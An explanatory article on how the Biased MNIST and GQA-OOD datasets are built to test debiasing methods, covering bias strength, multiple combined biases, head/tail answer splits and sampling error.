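# Testing debiasing methods on datasets with controlled bias: Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD

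## What a controlled-bias test measures

A debiasing method changes how a machine-learning model trains, aiming to stop it from relying on features that predict the correct answer in the training data but not in general. Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD are datasets for testing whether such methods work. Biased MNIST contains computer-generated images of handwritten digits, and whoever generates them chooses how many misleading features to include and how closely each one follows the digit. GQA-OOD contains questions about real photographs, with separate scores for questions whose correct answers are common and those whose correct answers are rare. *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?* (Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues, 2020) introduced GQA-OOD. *An Investigation of Critical Issues in Bias Mitigation Techniques* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2021) introduced Biased MNIST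 and tested seven debiasing methods on both datasets.

"Bias" in this literature means a statistical regularity in a dataset, which can but need not involve unfairness to people. Researchers often train hair-colour classifiers on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond men make up 0.86% of the training images. Shrestha and colleagues trained a network on it without debiasing, and the network correctly classified 99.3% of the non-blond men but 42.8% of the blond men.

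### Signal, bias variables and groups

Suppose a network is trained to name the digit in an image. In its training images, 70% of the 1s are green, 70% of the 2s are red, and so on, with a different colour for each of the ten digits. If the digits are equally common and the remaining images are spread evenly over the other colours, guessing the digit from colour alone is right 70% of the time. The network can learn to do this without learning any shapes.

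In Biased MNIST, the shape of the digit is the signal, the feature a model is supposed to use. Colour is a bias variable, meaning that it correlates with the correct answer in the training data but is irrelevant to the task. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) distinguish the two by asking whether changing a feature changes the correct answer. Many photographs of frogs show swamps, but a frog moved to a desert is still a frog, so the swamp is a bias variable. Redrawing a 1 as a 7 does change the correct answer, so shape is the signal.

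An image is aligned for a bias variable if it shows the value that goes with its class, and conflicting if it does not. If green goes with the digit 1, for example, a green 1 is aligned for digit colour and a red 1 is conflicting. *Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) instead calls an example aligned if the unwanted rule classifies it correctly. The two definitions agree on every image when each digit is paired with one colour. An image can be aligned for one bias variable and conflicting for another. Most 1s in Biased MNIST have a purple background, so a green 1 on any other background is aligned for digit colour but conflicting for background colour.

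Comparing accuracy on aligned and conflicting examples shows how much a model relies on a variable. On Biased MNIST with 70% alignment, Shrestha and colleagues tested a standard model, the same network trained with the ordinary loss and no debiasing. It correctly identified 74.6% of digits with aligned colours and 38.7% of those with conflicting colours.

A group is a finer division, containing all examples that share the same class and the same values of the chosen bias variables, such as all red 1s. Ten digits and ten digit colours make 100 groups, and adding ten background colours makes 1,000. In the example above, green 1s outnumber red 1s in the training data by 21 to 1. Unbiased accuracy removes that imbalance by counting every group equally, or by using a test set in which the bias variables are independent of the class.

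### Why ordinary test accuracy misses the fault

The usual way to test a model is to shuffle one collection of data and set part of it aside. Shuffling gives the training part and the test part the same correlations. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits from which Biased MNIST takes its name. The original digits came from different writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that both parts held a similar mix of writers. This discarded the information about which features stay reliable from one writer to the next. Similarly, a shuffled test won't expose a network that identifies digits by colour. If 70% of the 1s are green in both parts, the network's rule works as well in the test as it did in training.

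Bahng and colleagues gave each MNIST digit its own background colour, trained networks on these images, and tested them twice, once with the same link between colour and digit and once with colours assigned at random. When 99.9% of the training images had their digit's assigned colour, the standard model scored 100% on the first test and 10.4% on the second, where guessing would give 10%. When 99% did, it scored 100% and 89.1%. They also trained a network whose filters cover a single pixel each, so that it could detect colour but hardly any shape. It scored 100% and 10%. A model can therefore score 100% on the first test whether it recognises most digits by their shape or none.

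The remedy is out-of-distribution testing. In the sense that Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, give the term, the combinations of inputs and correct answers differ between training and test, and the difference lies in features that are irrelevant to the task. There is more than one way to create such a difference. A tester could train a model on frogs and birds in the wilderness and test it on frogs and birds indoors, a setting that Bahng and colleagues label cross-domain. Or the tester could train it on frogs in swamps and birds in the sky, then test it on frogs against the sky and birds in swamps. This is the cross-bias setting. The same values of the bias variable occur in training and test, equally often, but their link to the class has changed. With $B$ for the bias variable and $Y$ for the class,

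$$p_{\text{train}}(B) = p_{\text{test}}(B), \qquad p_{\text{train}}(B, Y) \neq p_{\text{test}}(B, Y).$$

If a network fails in unfamiliar indoor surroundings, the unfamiliarity may be the cause. If it fails on a red 1 after seeing plenty of red and plenty of 1s, unfamiliarity with the colour can't explain the failure, and the network is more likely relying on the link between colour and digit. Shrestha and colleagues use the cross-bias setting.

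### From one bias variable to several

Before Biased MNIST, a common test of this kind was Colored MNIST, whose only bias variable is colour. Researchers built it in different ways. Arjovsky and colleagues reduced the task to two classes, digits 0–4 and digits 5–9, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that a model using shape alone could reach at most 75% accuracy. The ink colour, red or green, matched the label in 80% of the images in one training set, 90% in the other and 10% in the test set. Ordinary training gave 87.4% accuracy on the training sets and 17.1% on the test set, far below the 50% expected from guessing. A network that saw only greyscale images scored 73.0% on the test set. Nam and colleagues kept all ten digits. Bahng and colleagues had already used the name Biased MNIST for a simpler dataset with coloured backgrounds, but here it refers to the later dataset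 by Shrestha and colleagues.

Even with a single bias variable, results depend heavily on the strength of the bias. The table gives the unbiased accuracy of standard models in two of these studies.

| Aligned share of training images | Nam and colleagues | Bahng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6% | – |
| 98% | 62.3% | – |
| 99% | 50.3% | 89.1% |
| 99.5% | 35.3% | 72.1% |
| 99.7% | – | 33.4% |
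| 99.9% | – | 10.4% |

In both columns, accuracy falls steeply as conflicting images become scarcer, so a method that performs well at one bias strength may be of little use at another. Results on one dataset are also a poor guide to results on another. In the rows for 99% and 99.5%, the accuracies are almost 40 points apart at the same bias strength, which must come from differences in how each team coloured its images and in the networks and training it used.

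A network may not rely on a bias even when the bias is strong in the data. Nam and colleagues trained networks to name the digit in data where colour was the bias variable, and unbiased accuracy was 50.3%, against 96.4% for networks trained on data without the correlation. When the networks had to name the colour instead, with the digit as the bias variable, accuracy was 99.97%, against 100%. They argue that a correlation does harm only when the bias variable is easier to learn than the signal. A tester who sets the strength of a bias therefore controls how well it predicts the answer, but still has to find out how much a network will use it.

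If colour is the only misleading feature, a debiasing method only has to stop the network from using colour. But if background and texture also predict the digit, the network may switch to them. Shrestha and colleagues built Biased MNIST for this reason, and they recommend test data in which researchers can control both the number of biases and their degree. When a method fails, researchers can then weaken all the biases, or remove some while keeping the rest at full strength, and see which change helps. More recently, *Multi Attribute Bias Mitigation via Representation Learning* (2025) proposes a method for multiple biases and still reports its results as unbiased accuracy and accuracy on conflicting examples.

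### Generated images and re-selected questions

Real data seldom have the form such a test requires. Bahng and colleagues note that balancing a set of frog and bird photographs means collecting the rare combinations or producing them artificially, and both are expensive.

A program generates every image in Biased MNIST. It places a digit in one cell of a grid and chooses the values of seven bias variables, including the digit's colour, its position and the texture. The tester therefore knows all the values for every image and can set the strength of each variable independently. However, the test is less realistic, since few systems will ever have to read coloured digits in a grid of distracting shapes.

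GQA-OOD uses real images but allows less control over the bias. Its task is visual question answering (VQA), in which a model answers a written question about an image. According to Teney and colleagues, most VQA models choose from a fixed list of candidate answers, typically more than a thousand. Many answers can be guessed from the question alone. In a widely used dataset of questions written by human annotators, "yes" is the correct answer to most questions that begin "Is there a". GQA, the dataset from which GQA-OOD derives, has about 1.7 million questions that a program generated from structured descriptions of real images. Kervadec and colleagues report that a network given only the questions answered 39.1% of GQA's test questions correctly, compared with 51.6% for a common model that also used the images.

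Kervadec and colleagues built GQA-OOD by selecting questions from GQA's existing validation and test data, and they left the training set unchanged. Whether an answer is rare depends on the context. "Red" is a common correct answer when the question is about the colour of a rose, but a rare one when it is about a violet. GQA-OOD therefore has no fixed table of misleading values like the one in Biased MNIST that ties green to the digit 1. The testers sort the correct answers in each context into a frequent head and a rare tail. They can choose where to draw the line between the two, but they can't change how often roses are red in the training data.

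Shrestha and colleagues name several sources of bias in VQA, including objects that often appear together, words that go with certain answers, and uneven answer frequencies within each type of question, and they consider it unrealistic to annotate every one. A low score on rare answers is therefore harder to interpret than a low score on red 1s in Biased MNIST. The model may be following the training frequencies, or it may have had too few examples of the rare answer to learn it. GQA-OOD is also only partly natural. Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that its generated questions have a limited vocabulary and artificial syntax, but argue that these limits are acceptable because generating the questions excludes those that require outside knowledge and gives the tester better control over the data.

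### Explicit and implicit methods

Shrestha and colleagues sort debiasing methods into explicit methods, which receive labels for the bias variables during training, and implicit methods, which do not. An explicit method might use those labels to identify images from small groups and give them more weight. Implicit methods have to find the difficult examples without bias labels. Nam and colleagues' method, for example, trains two networks at the same time. One learns to exaggerate whatever bias it picks up early on, and the other learns with extra weight on the examples that the first does poorly on.

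Bias labels are hard to obtain outside the laboratory because somebody has to identify the bias variable and then annotate the data. Shrestha and colleagues point out that some biases are discovered only years later. Researchers still develop explicit methods, however. The method in *DISCO* (2025) requires labels for the bias variables during training, and its impact statement discusses the ethical difficulty of assigning demographic labels to people.

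The two-way division is slightly too simple, because a method can do without labels and still depend on knowing what kind of bias to expect. For example, its designers may build a network that can use only small patches of an image, so that it picks up colour or texture. Nam and colleagues put such methods in a separate category, bias-tailored supervision. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) adds methods that look for unknown biases after training. For the experiments on Biased MNIST and GQA-OOD, though, the most important distinction is whether a method has access to labels, and the two datasets differ in how those labels become available. A program generates the Biased MNIST images, so labels for all seven variables exist from the start. A tester can reveal one variable to an explicit method, hide the other six, and check whether the model still relies on those six. On GQA-OOD the tester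 must first decide what to label. Shrestha and colleagues tried four choices, which divided the data into anywhere from 2 to 133,328 groups.

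## Building Biased MNIST: setting the number and strength of biases

Two versions of Biased MNIST are in use. Shrestha and colleagues described the original in 2021. Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan built a larger one in *OccamNets* (2022) to test a new network architecture. The names "version 1" and "version 2" distinguish them here, though the papers don't number them.

### Version 1: seven variables on a 3×3 grid

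An image in version 1 is a grid of three by three cells. One cell contains the handwritten digit that the network has to name, and other cells contain distracting shapes. There are seven bias variables:

- the background colour
- the colour of the digit
- the position of the digit in the grid
- the distracting shapes in the other cells
- the colour of those shapes
- the type of texture
- the colour of the texture

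Each variable has ten possible values, and each digit is paired with one of them. The same colour can be paired with different digits in different variables. For example, green is paired with 1 as a digit colour but with 2 as a background colour.

The program works through the variables for each image. With a probability called p_bias, it picks the value that goes with the digit, the tied value. Otherwise it picks one of the other nine values, all equally likely. With $Y$ for the digit, $B_i$ for the $i$-th bias variable, $t_i(y)$ for the value tied to digit $y$, and $p_i$ for that variable's p_bias,

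$$P(B_i = t_i(y) \mid Y = y) = p_i, \qquad P(B_i = v \mid Y = y) = \frac{1 - p_i}{9} \quad \text{for each } v \neq t_i(y).$$

Shrestha and colleagues set p_bias to 0.7 for all seven variables in the training set and to 0.1 in the test set. At 0.1, each of the nine other values also has a probability of 0.9/9 = 0.1, so all ten values are equally likely whatever the digit is. Setting p_bias to 0.1 therefore removes the bias. Setting it to 0 would not, because the tied value would never appear with its own digit, and a network could use it to rule that digit out.

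Changing p_bias doesn't change how common each value is overall. If the ten digits are equally frequent and each has its own tied value, any given value appears in

$$\frac{1}{10}\,p + \frac{9}{10} \cdot \frac{1-p}{9} = \frac{1}{10}$$

of the images, for any $p$. The training and test sets then contain equally many green digits and differ only in which digits are green. This is the condition for the cross-bias setting.

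Position is an exception because a 3×3 grid has nine cells and there are ten digits, so if every digit is tied to a cell, at least two must share one. This probably has little effect on results, since the standard model hardly used position. It correctly named 48.3% of digits in aligned positions and 41.6% in conflicting ones, a gap of 6.7 points, compared with 35.9 points for digit colour. Shrestha and colleagues suggest that ordinary convolutional networks can't use position information, and the gap widened when they added layers that give the network coordinates.

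For convenience, Shrestha and colleagues set p_bias to 0.7 for every bias. They also varied it from 0.5 to 0.9, and the unbiased accuracy of every method they tried fell as p_bias rose.

### Version 2: six variables on a 5×5 grid

Images in version 2 measure 160×160 pixels and have a grid of five by five cells, which makes each cell 32 pixels wide. The program again places the digit somewhere in the grid, but its position is no longer a bias variable. There are six:

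- the size of the digit, measured by how many cells it occupies
- the colour of the digit
- the type of background texture
- the colour of the texture
- the letters that appear alongside the digit
- the colour of those letters

This version drops background colour and position from version 1, adds digit size, and replaces the distracting shapes with letters. The dataset has 50,000 training images, 10,000 validation images for choosing settings, and 10,000 test images. Shrestha and colleagues set p_bias to 0.95 in the training set for their main experiments and left the validation and test sets unbiased.

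The rise from 0.7 to 0.95 increases the ratio of a digit's training images in its tied colour to those in any one other colour from 21:1 in version 1 to 171:1 in version 2. If the digits are equally common, each has 5,000 training images in version 2. For any given variable, about 250 of these conflict with the bias, or about 28 for each of the nine other values.

These numbers assume that each variable again has ten values. Shrestha and colleagues don't state this for version 2, but their results are consistent with it. A ResNet-18, a common image-classification network, correctly classified 87.2% of digits with an aligned size and 31.3% of those with a conflicting size. If a tenth of the test images are aligned, overall accuracy should be 0.1 × 87.2 + 0.9 × 31.3 = 36.9%, and they report 36.8%. The same calculation for each of the other five variables also matches the reported overall accuracy.

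### How moderate biases add up

In version 1, a network that relied on digit colour alone would be wrong on 30% of the training images. It can do much better by combining variables, by an amount that depends on how often they indicate the same digit in one image. Neither paper gives this frequency, but it can be calculated from p_bias if the program draws each variable separately once the digit is fixed. The description of version 2 suggests separate draws, since Shrestha and colleagues write that 95% of 1s appear with the letter "a", "not necessarily colored red". The calculations below assume separate draws, and their results don't come from the papers.

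In version 1, an image is aligned on all seven variables with probability 0.7⁷, or 8.2%. It conflicts on all seven with probability 0.3⁷, or 0.02%. Most images are mixed, and 79% are aligned on four, five or six variables.

A classifier can ignore the digit's shape and still be right on 98.3% of the training images. For each of the ten digits, it counts how many of the seven variables have the value tied to that digit. It then picks the digit with the most matches, guessing if there is a tie. When four or more variables match the correct digit, as they do in 87.4% of training images, the classifier is always right because at most three can match any wrong digit. It is usually right with three matches too, because the other four variables seldom match the same wrong digit. On the unbiased test set, it is right 10% of the time, no better than guessing.

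Counting is also the best possible rule for a classifier that can't see the shape. If $m(y)$ is the number of variables that show the value tied to digit $y$, and the digits are equally common, the odds between any two digits $y$ and $z$ are

$$\frac{P(Y = y \mid B_1, \dots, B_7)}{P(Y = z \mid B_1, \dots, B_7)} = 21^{\,m(y) - m(z)}.$$

Each additional match multiplies the odds by 21, so the digit with the most matches is the most probable. The shared cell for position makes the 98.3% figure slightly too high. If the classifier ignores position and counts matches on the other six variables, it is still right 97.1% of the time.

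The table shows how the shortcut improves as variables are added at a p_bias of 0.7.

| Number of variables | Images aligned on all | Images aligned on none | Accuracy of counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| 2 | 49% | 9% | 70% |
| 3 | 34.3% | 2.7% | 84.0% |
| 4 | 24.0% | 0.81% | 91.5% |
| 5 | 16.8% | 0.24% | 95.1% |
| 6 | 11.8% | 0.07% | 97.1% |
| 7 | 8.2% | 0.02% | 98.3% |

A second variable doesn't improve accuracy, because when two variables disagree, a model can't tell which is right. With three or more, it can follow the majority. A single variable would have to be aligned in 98.3% of the images to match the accuracy of all seven together, so many moderate biases can act together like one strong bias.

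They do so only if the network combines them, and the standard model in version 1 seems to have used at least six. Its accuracy was 25 to 36 points higher on aligned than on conflicting images for every variable except position. When the variables in an unbiased test set are drawn separately, none is correlated with any other, so a gap for texture can't be caused by the network's reliance on colour.

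In version 2, 73.5% of training images are aligned on all six variables, and another 23.2% are aligned on five. The probability that an image conflicts on all six is 0.05⁶, about 1 in 64 million, so a training set of 50,000 images will almost certainly contain no such image. Only about 110 of these 50,000 images conflict on three or more variables. The counting classifier would make about two mistakes on the training set.

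In the test set, p_bias is 0.1, so 53% of the images in version 2, or about 5,300, conflict on all six variables. Such images are practically absent from training, although the network has seen every colour and every size with every digit.

Shrestha and colleagues' own architecture reached 98% accuracy when trained with p_bias at 0.5, but about 63% when trained at 0.95. The digits are therefore legible enough despite the clutter of letters and textures, and the drop in accuracy comes from the stronger biases, which leave fewer training images that contradict them. At 0.5, about 780 of the 50,000 training images conflict on all six variables, and picking the digit that the most variables point to gives the right answer 82% of the time.

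The counting rule's accuracy doesn't by itself predict how much harm the biases do. At a p_bias of 0.75, counting would be right 98.5% of the time in version 2, about the same as in version 1. Yet Shrestha and colleagues describe the bias at that level as not severe, and all the methods they compared reached similar accuracy. Networks differ in how readily they combine several weak clues, and a rule based on six variables may be harder to learn than one based on a single colour.

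### Datasets with nearly the same name

In the simpler Biased MNIST of Bahng and colleagues, the background has the colour assigned to the digit with probability ρ, and the other colours share the remaining probability equally (*Unsupervised Learning of Unbiased Visual Representations*, 2022). The later Biased MNIST applied the same rule to several variables. *BAdd* (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2024), which proposes a debiasing method, gives the usual strengths for the simpler dataset as 0.99 to 0.999, much higher than those used in the later one.

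Sarridis and colleagues created a further variant, FB-Biased-MNIST, in which both the foreground (the digit) and the background have biased colours. They chose lower strengths of 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 because the dataset is more complex. If the two colours are independent for a given digit, one image in 100 conflicts on both at 0.9, but only one in 10,000 at 0.99. As the table above shows for 0.7, two equally strong biases predict the digit no better than one, and this holds at any strength. The second colour still makes the test harder, because a network that learns to ignore the background can use the digit's colour instead.

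Where the colour appears also matters. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* (2020) points out that the bias variable overlaps the signal when the digit is coloured, but is separate from it when the background is coloured. A method might succeed with coloured backgrounds by ignoring everything outside the digit, which wouldn't help when the digit itself has the misleading colour.

| Dataset | Bias variables | Strength in training |
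|---|---|---|
| Biased MNIST, version 1 | seven | 0.7 |
| Biased MNIST, version 2 | six | 0.95 |
| Biased MNIST of Bahng and colleagues | background colour | usually 0.99 to 0.999 |
| FB-Biased-MNIST | background colour, digit colour | 0.9 to 0.99 |

Spelling does not help tell the versions apart, so the number of bias variables is a safer guide than the name. Bahng and colleagues and Shrestha and colleagues both write "Biased MNIST", while Sarridis and colleagues add a hyphen for the single-colour dataset. The US National Science Foundation's public repository has an entry for *BiasedMNIST*, written as one word, which is presumably version 2 because it lists the same two research grants that the *OccamNets* paper acknowledges.

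*Mitigating Dataset Bias by Using Per-sample Gradient* (2022) introduces a similar digit dataset, Multi-Bias MNIST, which also has seven bias variables. Its images are 56×56 pixels and combine the digit with an item of clothing, a Japanese character and an English character. The bias variables are these three added objects, their colours and the colour of the digit.

*Learning Not to Learn* (2018) sets the strength of the bias in its Colored MNIST with a variance rather than a probability. Each digit has a mean colour, and the program draws the colour of each training image from a normal distribution around that mean. The smaller the variance, the more closely colour follows the digit. The variance ranges from 0.02 in the most biased training set to 0.05 in the least biased. Each test image gets one of the ten mean colours at random. As the variance grows, the bias weakens because the colours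 of different digits begin to overlap. No fixed share of the training images conflicts with the bias, so there is no simple way to convert a variance into a p_bias.

### Choices in building a test set

Adding bias variables strengthens the combined shortcut, even if the strength of each stays at 0.7, and multiplies the number of groups. Version 2 has ten digits and six variables with ten values each, which makes ten million possible groups for 50,000 training images. The ten groups in which all six variables align with the digit hold about 3,700 images each. The 540 groups with exactly one conflicting variable hold about 21 each. The 12,150 groups with two conflicts share about 1,500 images, so most of them are empty. A method that tries to treat all groups equally has no training images for the empty ones.

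Each variable also needs a list of values. Bahng and colleagues consider it infeasible to list all the textures that occur in natural images. A generator avoids this problem by using only ten, but it then tests a much simpler kind of texture bias than the one found in photographs. Bahng and colleagues also warn that a generator with predefined biases may model the wrong ones. And as the results for position showed, a variable can be biased in the data without making the task harder if the network can't use it.

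The tester must next decide whether to make all the biases equally strong. *Discover and Mitigate Unknown Biases with Debiasing Alternate Networks* (2022) criticises Biased MNIST for giving all seven variables the same strength. Its own dataset, Multi-Color MNIST, has two background colour biases of different strengths, which the paper considers more common in practice. Learning from Failure, the method that had done best on Biased MNIST, discovered only the stronger of the two. This is a fair objection to the published settings, but the procedure allows a different p_bias for each variable, so a tester could repeat the comparison on Biased MNIST without building a new dataset. A match on a variable with a p_bias of 0.95 multiplies the odds for a digit by 171, and a match on a variable with a p_bias of 0.7 multiplies them by 21. Two weak biases that favour the same digit would together multiply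 its odds by 441 (21 × 21), which outweighs one strong bias.

The strength of a bias can also differ between classes. Sarridis and colleagues report that 23.9% of the women in CelebA have blond hair, but only 2.1% of the men. Lipstick is also unevenly linked to gender, as 80.6% of the women wear it and 99.4% of the men don't. But in Biased MNIST, the link between colour and digit is equally strong for every digit.

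A builder must also decide whether to draw the variables separately. If the program instead made one draw per image and aligned either all the variables or none, 70% of the images in version 1 would be aligned on all seven variables and 30% on none. Each variable would still be aligned 70% of the time, but counting matches would be right for only 70% of the images instead of 98.3%. A tester therefore needs to know how the biases occur together, as well as how strong each one is, to judge how hard a dataset is.

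The number and strength of the biases largely determine whether any fully conflicting images remain in the training set. Sarridis and colleagues explain why such images matter and why a handful may not be enough. Once a network predicts the aligned images well from a bias variable, its loss on them is close to zero, so the next update depends mostly on the conflicting images. That update makes the network rely less on the bias variable, which raises the loss on the far more numerous aligned images. Later updates reduce that loss by making the network rely on the bias variable again.

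Many debiasing methods give extra weight to conflicting images, and Sarridis and colleagues assume in their formulation that the training set contains at least some. *Latent Adversarial Debiasing* does not need them. It reports 98.8% accuracy on an unbiased test set after training on digits whose background colour was aligned in every image. The method alters the colours in the training data so that they no longer follow the digit. A dataset without conflicting images can therefore test methods of this kind, but not methods that reweight conflicting images, because it has none to reweight.

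Version 2 lies between these cases. More than a quarter of its training images conflict on at least one variable, so a method can find exceptions to each bias separately. A method that needs images that conflict on all six variables at once will almost certainly find none. If a single draw per image decided all six, at the same p_bias of 0.95, there would be about 2,500 such images.

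## Building GQA-OOD: selecting rare answers from an existing dataset

Testers can strengthen the biases in Biased MNIST by generating new images. Kervadec and colleagues built GQA-OOD from GQA's existing questions, so they had to find contexts in those questions where a few correct answers dominate.

### The questions in GQA

Hudson and Manning (2019) built *GQA* from 113,018 photographs, each with a scene graph, a structured description that lists the objects in the photograph, such as an apple or a table. It also gives each object's position, attributes, such as colour or material, and relations to other objects, such as "on" or "to the left of". The annotators who wrote the scene graphs had used their own words, so Hudson and Manning first reduced the descriptions to a common vocabulary of 2,690 objects, attributes and relations.

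A program then filled in question patterns from each graph. If the graph contains a red apple on a white table, the program can produce "What color is the apple on the white table?" and take the answer, "red", from the graph. Hudson and Manning wrote 250 of the 524 patterns by hand and adapted the other 274 from human-written questions in an earlier dataset. For questions about things that are absent, the program substitutes a plausible wrong detail, such as ice cream when the girl in the image is eating cake.

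This produced 22.7 million questions. Each has a functional program, a list of steps that lead to the answer. For the question about the apple, the steps are to find the table, check that it is white, find the apple on it and report the apple's colour. Because these steps define each question exactly, Hudson and Manning could use them to give every question two labels. The global label gives the type of answer, such as colour, and the local label adds the subject, as in the colour of apples. Questions with the same local label form a local group.

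The answers within these groups were very uneven at first, so Hudson and Manning removed many of the questions with common answers. They limited the ratio between each answer's frequency and the next most common answer's, which kept the answers in the same order of frequency. If red was the most common colour for apples before, it still is, but by a smaller margin. They also removed near-duplicates and adjusted the mix of question types. This produced the balanced version of GQA, with 1.7 million questions, which Kervadec and colleagues used for GQA-OOD.

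Balancing left a good deal of bias in the dataset. Hudson and Manning tested a baseline that doesn't use the image and always gives the most common answer in the question's local group, and it answered 31.3% of the test questions correctly.

Hudson and Manning divided the data by photograph, so all questions about one photograph are in the same split. They later added a smaller development split called testdev. According to Stanford's description of the data files, the final test questions come without answers or group labels. Outsiders therefore can't sort these questions by whether their answers are common or rare, so GQA-OOD has only validation and testdev splits.

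### Finding the uneven groups

GQA's validation split has about 132,000 questions in 36,832 local groups, or three to four per group on average. In roughly 70% of the groups, all questions have the same correct answer. Kervadec and colleagues discarded these groups, which hold a small share of the questions and have no rare answer to compare with a common one.

For the remaining groups, they measured how evenly the questions are spread over the answers. If a group has $d$ different correct answers and $p_i$ is the share of its questions with answer $i$, its normalised entropy is

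$$\bar{e} = -\frac{1}{\log d}\sum_{i=1}^{d} p_i \log p_i .$$

The value is 1 when all answers are equally common and approaches 0 when one answer accounts for nearly every question. The sum alone is the Shannon entropy, which tends to be higher in groups with more answers. Dividing it by $\log d$, its maximum for $d$ answers, makes groups with different numbers of answers comparable.

In an invented group of 100 questions about the colour of roses, the correct answer is red for 60, white for 25, yellow for 10 and blue for 5. The group's entropy before normalisation is 1.03, using natural logarithms. A perfectly balanced group of yes/no questions has a lower entropy, 0.69, although its answers are more evenly spread. After normalisation, the entropy is about 0.75 for the rose group and 1 for the yes/no group.

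Kervadec and colleagues kept the groups with a normalised entropy below 0.9, a threshold they chose empirically. The rose group would pass. A group with two answers passes only if the more common one accounts for more than about 68% of the questions. In the validation split, 3,849 groups passed. They make up about a tenth of all groups and contain 39% of the questions.

Kervadec and colleagues found that the filter also leaves GQA-OOD with a higher proportion of open questions, such as "What color is the rose?", than GQA. Questions with two possible answers are easier to balance, so the filter removes more of them. Open questions are also harder. The best model that Hudson and Manning tested answered 38.9% of GQA's open questions correctly and 71.2% of the others. A model may therefore score lower on GQA-OOD than on GQA partly because a larger share of its questions are open. Comparing common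 and rare answers within GQA-OOD avoids much of this problem because every group contributes to both.

### Separating head from tail

Within each group, Kervadec and colleagues assign an answer to the tail if its count is at most α times the group's mean count per answer. With $n_i$ for the number of questions that have answer $i$, the condition is

$$n_i \le \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} n_j .$$

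All other answers belong to the head. The standard setting is α = 1.2. An early version of the paper uses 1 + α as the multiple and sets α to 0.2, which gives the same threshold.

The four rose colours have a mean count of 25, so the thresholds are 30 questions at α = 1.2, 12.5 at α = 0.5 and 7.5 at α = 0.3.

| Correct answer | Questions | α = 1.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 60 | head | head | head |
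| white | 25 | tail | head | head |
| yellow | 10 | tail | tail | head |
| blue | 5 | tail | tail | tail |

At the standard setting, the tail includes answers up to 20% more common than average. It therefore includes white, which is exactly as common as the average answer and is correct for a quarter of the questions. A model could do well on this tail without recognising anything unusual. If it ignored the image and always answered "white", it would be right on 25 of the 40 tail questions, or 62.5%. At α = 0.3, where only blue remains in the tail, it would get none right.

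How rare an answer must be to belong to the tail also depends on the number of answers in its group. At α = 1.2, an answer that is correct for 30% of a group's questions is in the tail if the group has two answers but in the head if it has ten.

For each split, the GQA-OOD repository provides one file of head questions, one of tail questions and one with both. The files use GQA's format, so a tester can run GQA's existing evaluation script on each one to get head, tail and overall accuracy.

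### Rare in which data?

Judging by the published sizes, Kervadec and colleagues appear to have counted answers within each evaluation split, although training counts would define rarity more directly, since a model learns which answers are common from the training set. All 3,849 validation groups and all 471 testdev groups contain both head and tail questions. Counting within each split would produce this pattern automatically, because an uneven group nearly always has answers on both sides of the head/tail threshold. With training counts, some testdev groups would probably contain only head or only tail questions by chance, since they average just six questions, and Kervadec and colleagues would have had to remove those groups in a further step. The construction scripts in the repository could confirm this inference.

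If the inference is right, some tail answers are rare only by accident. Suppose two answers are equally common in training and testdev contains four questions from their group. If each question is equally likely to have either answer, there is a 50% chance of a three-to-one split. That split has a normalised entropy of 0.81, so the group passes the filter and the answer with one question becomes a tail answer, though it should be no harder for a model than the other. Such accidents tend to shrink the measured difference between head and tail. They should matter less in the validation split, where the selected groups have 13 questions on average.

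### Size and sampling error

| | Validation | Testdev |
|---|---|---|
| Local groups | 3,849 | 471 |
| All questions | 51,045 | 2,796 |
| Head questions | 33,882 | 1,733 |
| Tail questions | 17,163 | 1,063 |
| Photographs with tail questions | 6,632 | 330 |

The testdev tail is small enough for chance to affect comparisons between models. If $a$ is a model's accuracy and its $n$ questions are independent, the 95% margin of error is

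$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}} .$$

For an accuracy near 50% on 1,063 questions, the margin of error is about ±3 points. A model with a measured tail accuracy of 45% could plausibly have a true accuracy from 42% to 48%. The margin on the validation tail is about ±0.75 points.

The real margin of error on testdev is wider because the questions aren't independent. The 1,063 tail questions concern 330 photographs, or about three per photograph, and a model that misreads a dark or cluttered scene may fail on every question about it. As an illustration, a correlation of 0.1 between answers about the same photograph would widen the margin to about ±3.3 points, and a correlation of 0.3 would widen it to about ±3.9.

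Two models are easier to compare when they answer the same questions, because only the questions that one gets right and the other gets wrong affect the difference in their scores. If these make up 20% of the tail questions, the margin of error for a small difference is about ±2.7 points, without allowing for questions that share a photograph. Kervadec and colleagues trained several of their models at least four times from different random starting points and reported the spread of the scores. That spread measures how much the training varies, but it doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 1,063 tail questions, since every run is tested on the same ones.

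The validation tail has sixteen times as many questions, but it isn't a simple substitute for the testdev tail. Many VQA models use an object detector, a separate network that finds and describes the objects in an image. The GQA team at Stanford warns that detectors trained on Visual Genome, the collection that supplied GQA's scene graphs, may give misleading scores on the validation split because they were trained on some of its photographs. It recommends testdev, which doesn't have this overlap. Kervadec and colleagues had a similar problem with LXMERT, a model that first trains on a large collection of images and sentences, and had to remove GQA's validation examples from that collection before using the validation split. Testers also use validation data to choose a method's settings, which makes it less suitable for the final score.

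### What the tester controls

Once a model has answered the questions, a tester can score it at any value of α without retraining it. Lowering α leaves only the rarer answers in the tail, so a plot of accuracy against α shows how performance changes with rarity. In Biased MNIST, each new value of p_bias in the training set requires new images and retraining.

A lower α also leaves fewer questions in the tail. In the rose example, the tail shrinks from 40 questions at α = 1.2 to 5 at α = 0.3. If the testdev tail shrank in the same proportion, it would have about 133 questions and a margin of error of ±8.5 points. Kervadec and colleagues plot their curves on the validation split, where more questions remain at low α.

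Changing α has no effect on what the model has learned, because the training set stays the same. Kervadec and colleagues kept it that way because they wanted debiasing methods to cope with the regularities of ordinary training data. An earlier benchmark, VQA-CP, instead rearranges the data so that common answers differ between training and test. Hudson and Manning had already objected that this may penalise models unfairly for learning real properties of the world, since an educated guess is reasonable when nothing better is available. GQA-OOD partly meets the objection by also scoring the head, where such guesses are often right.

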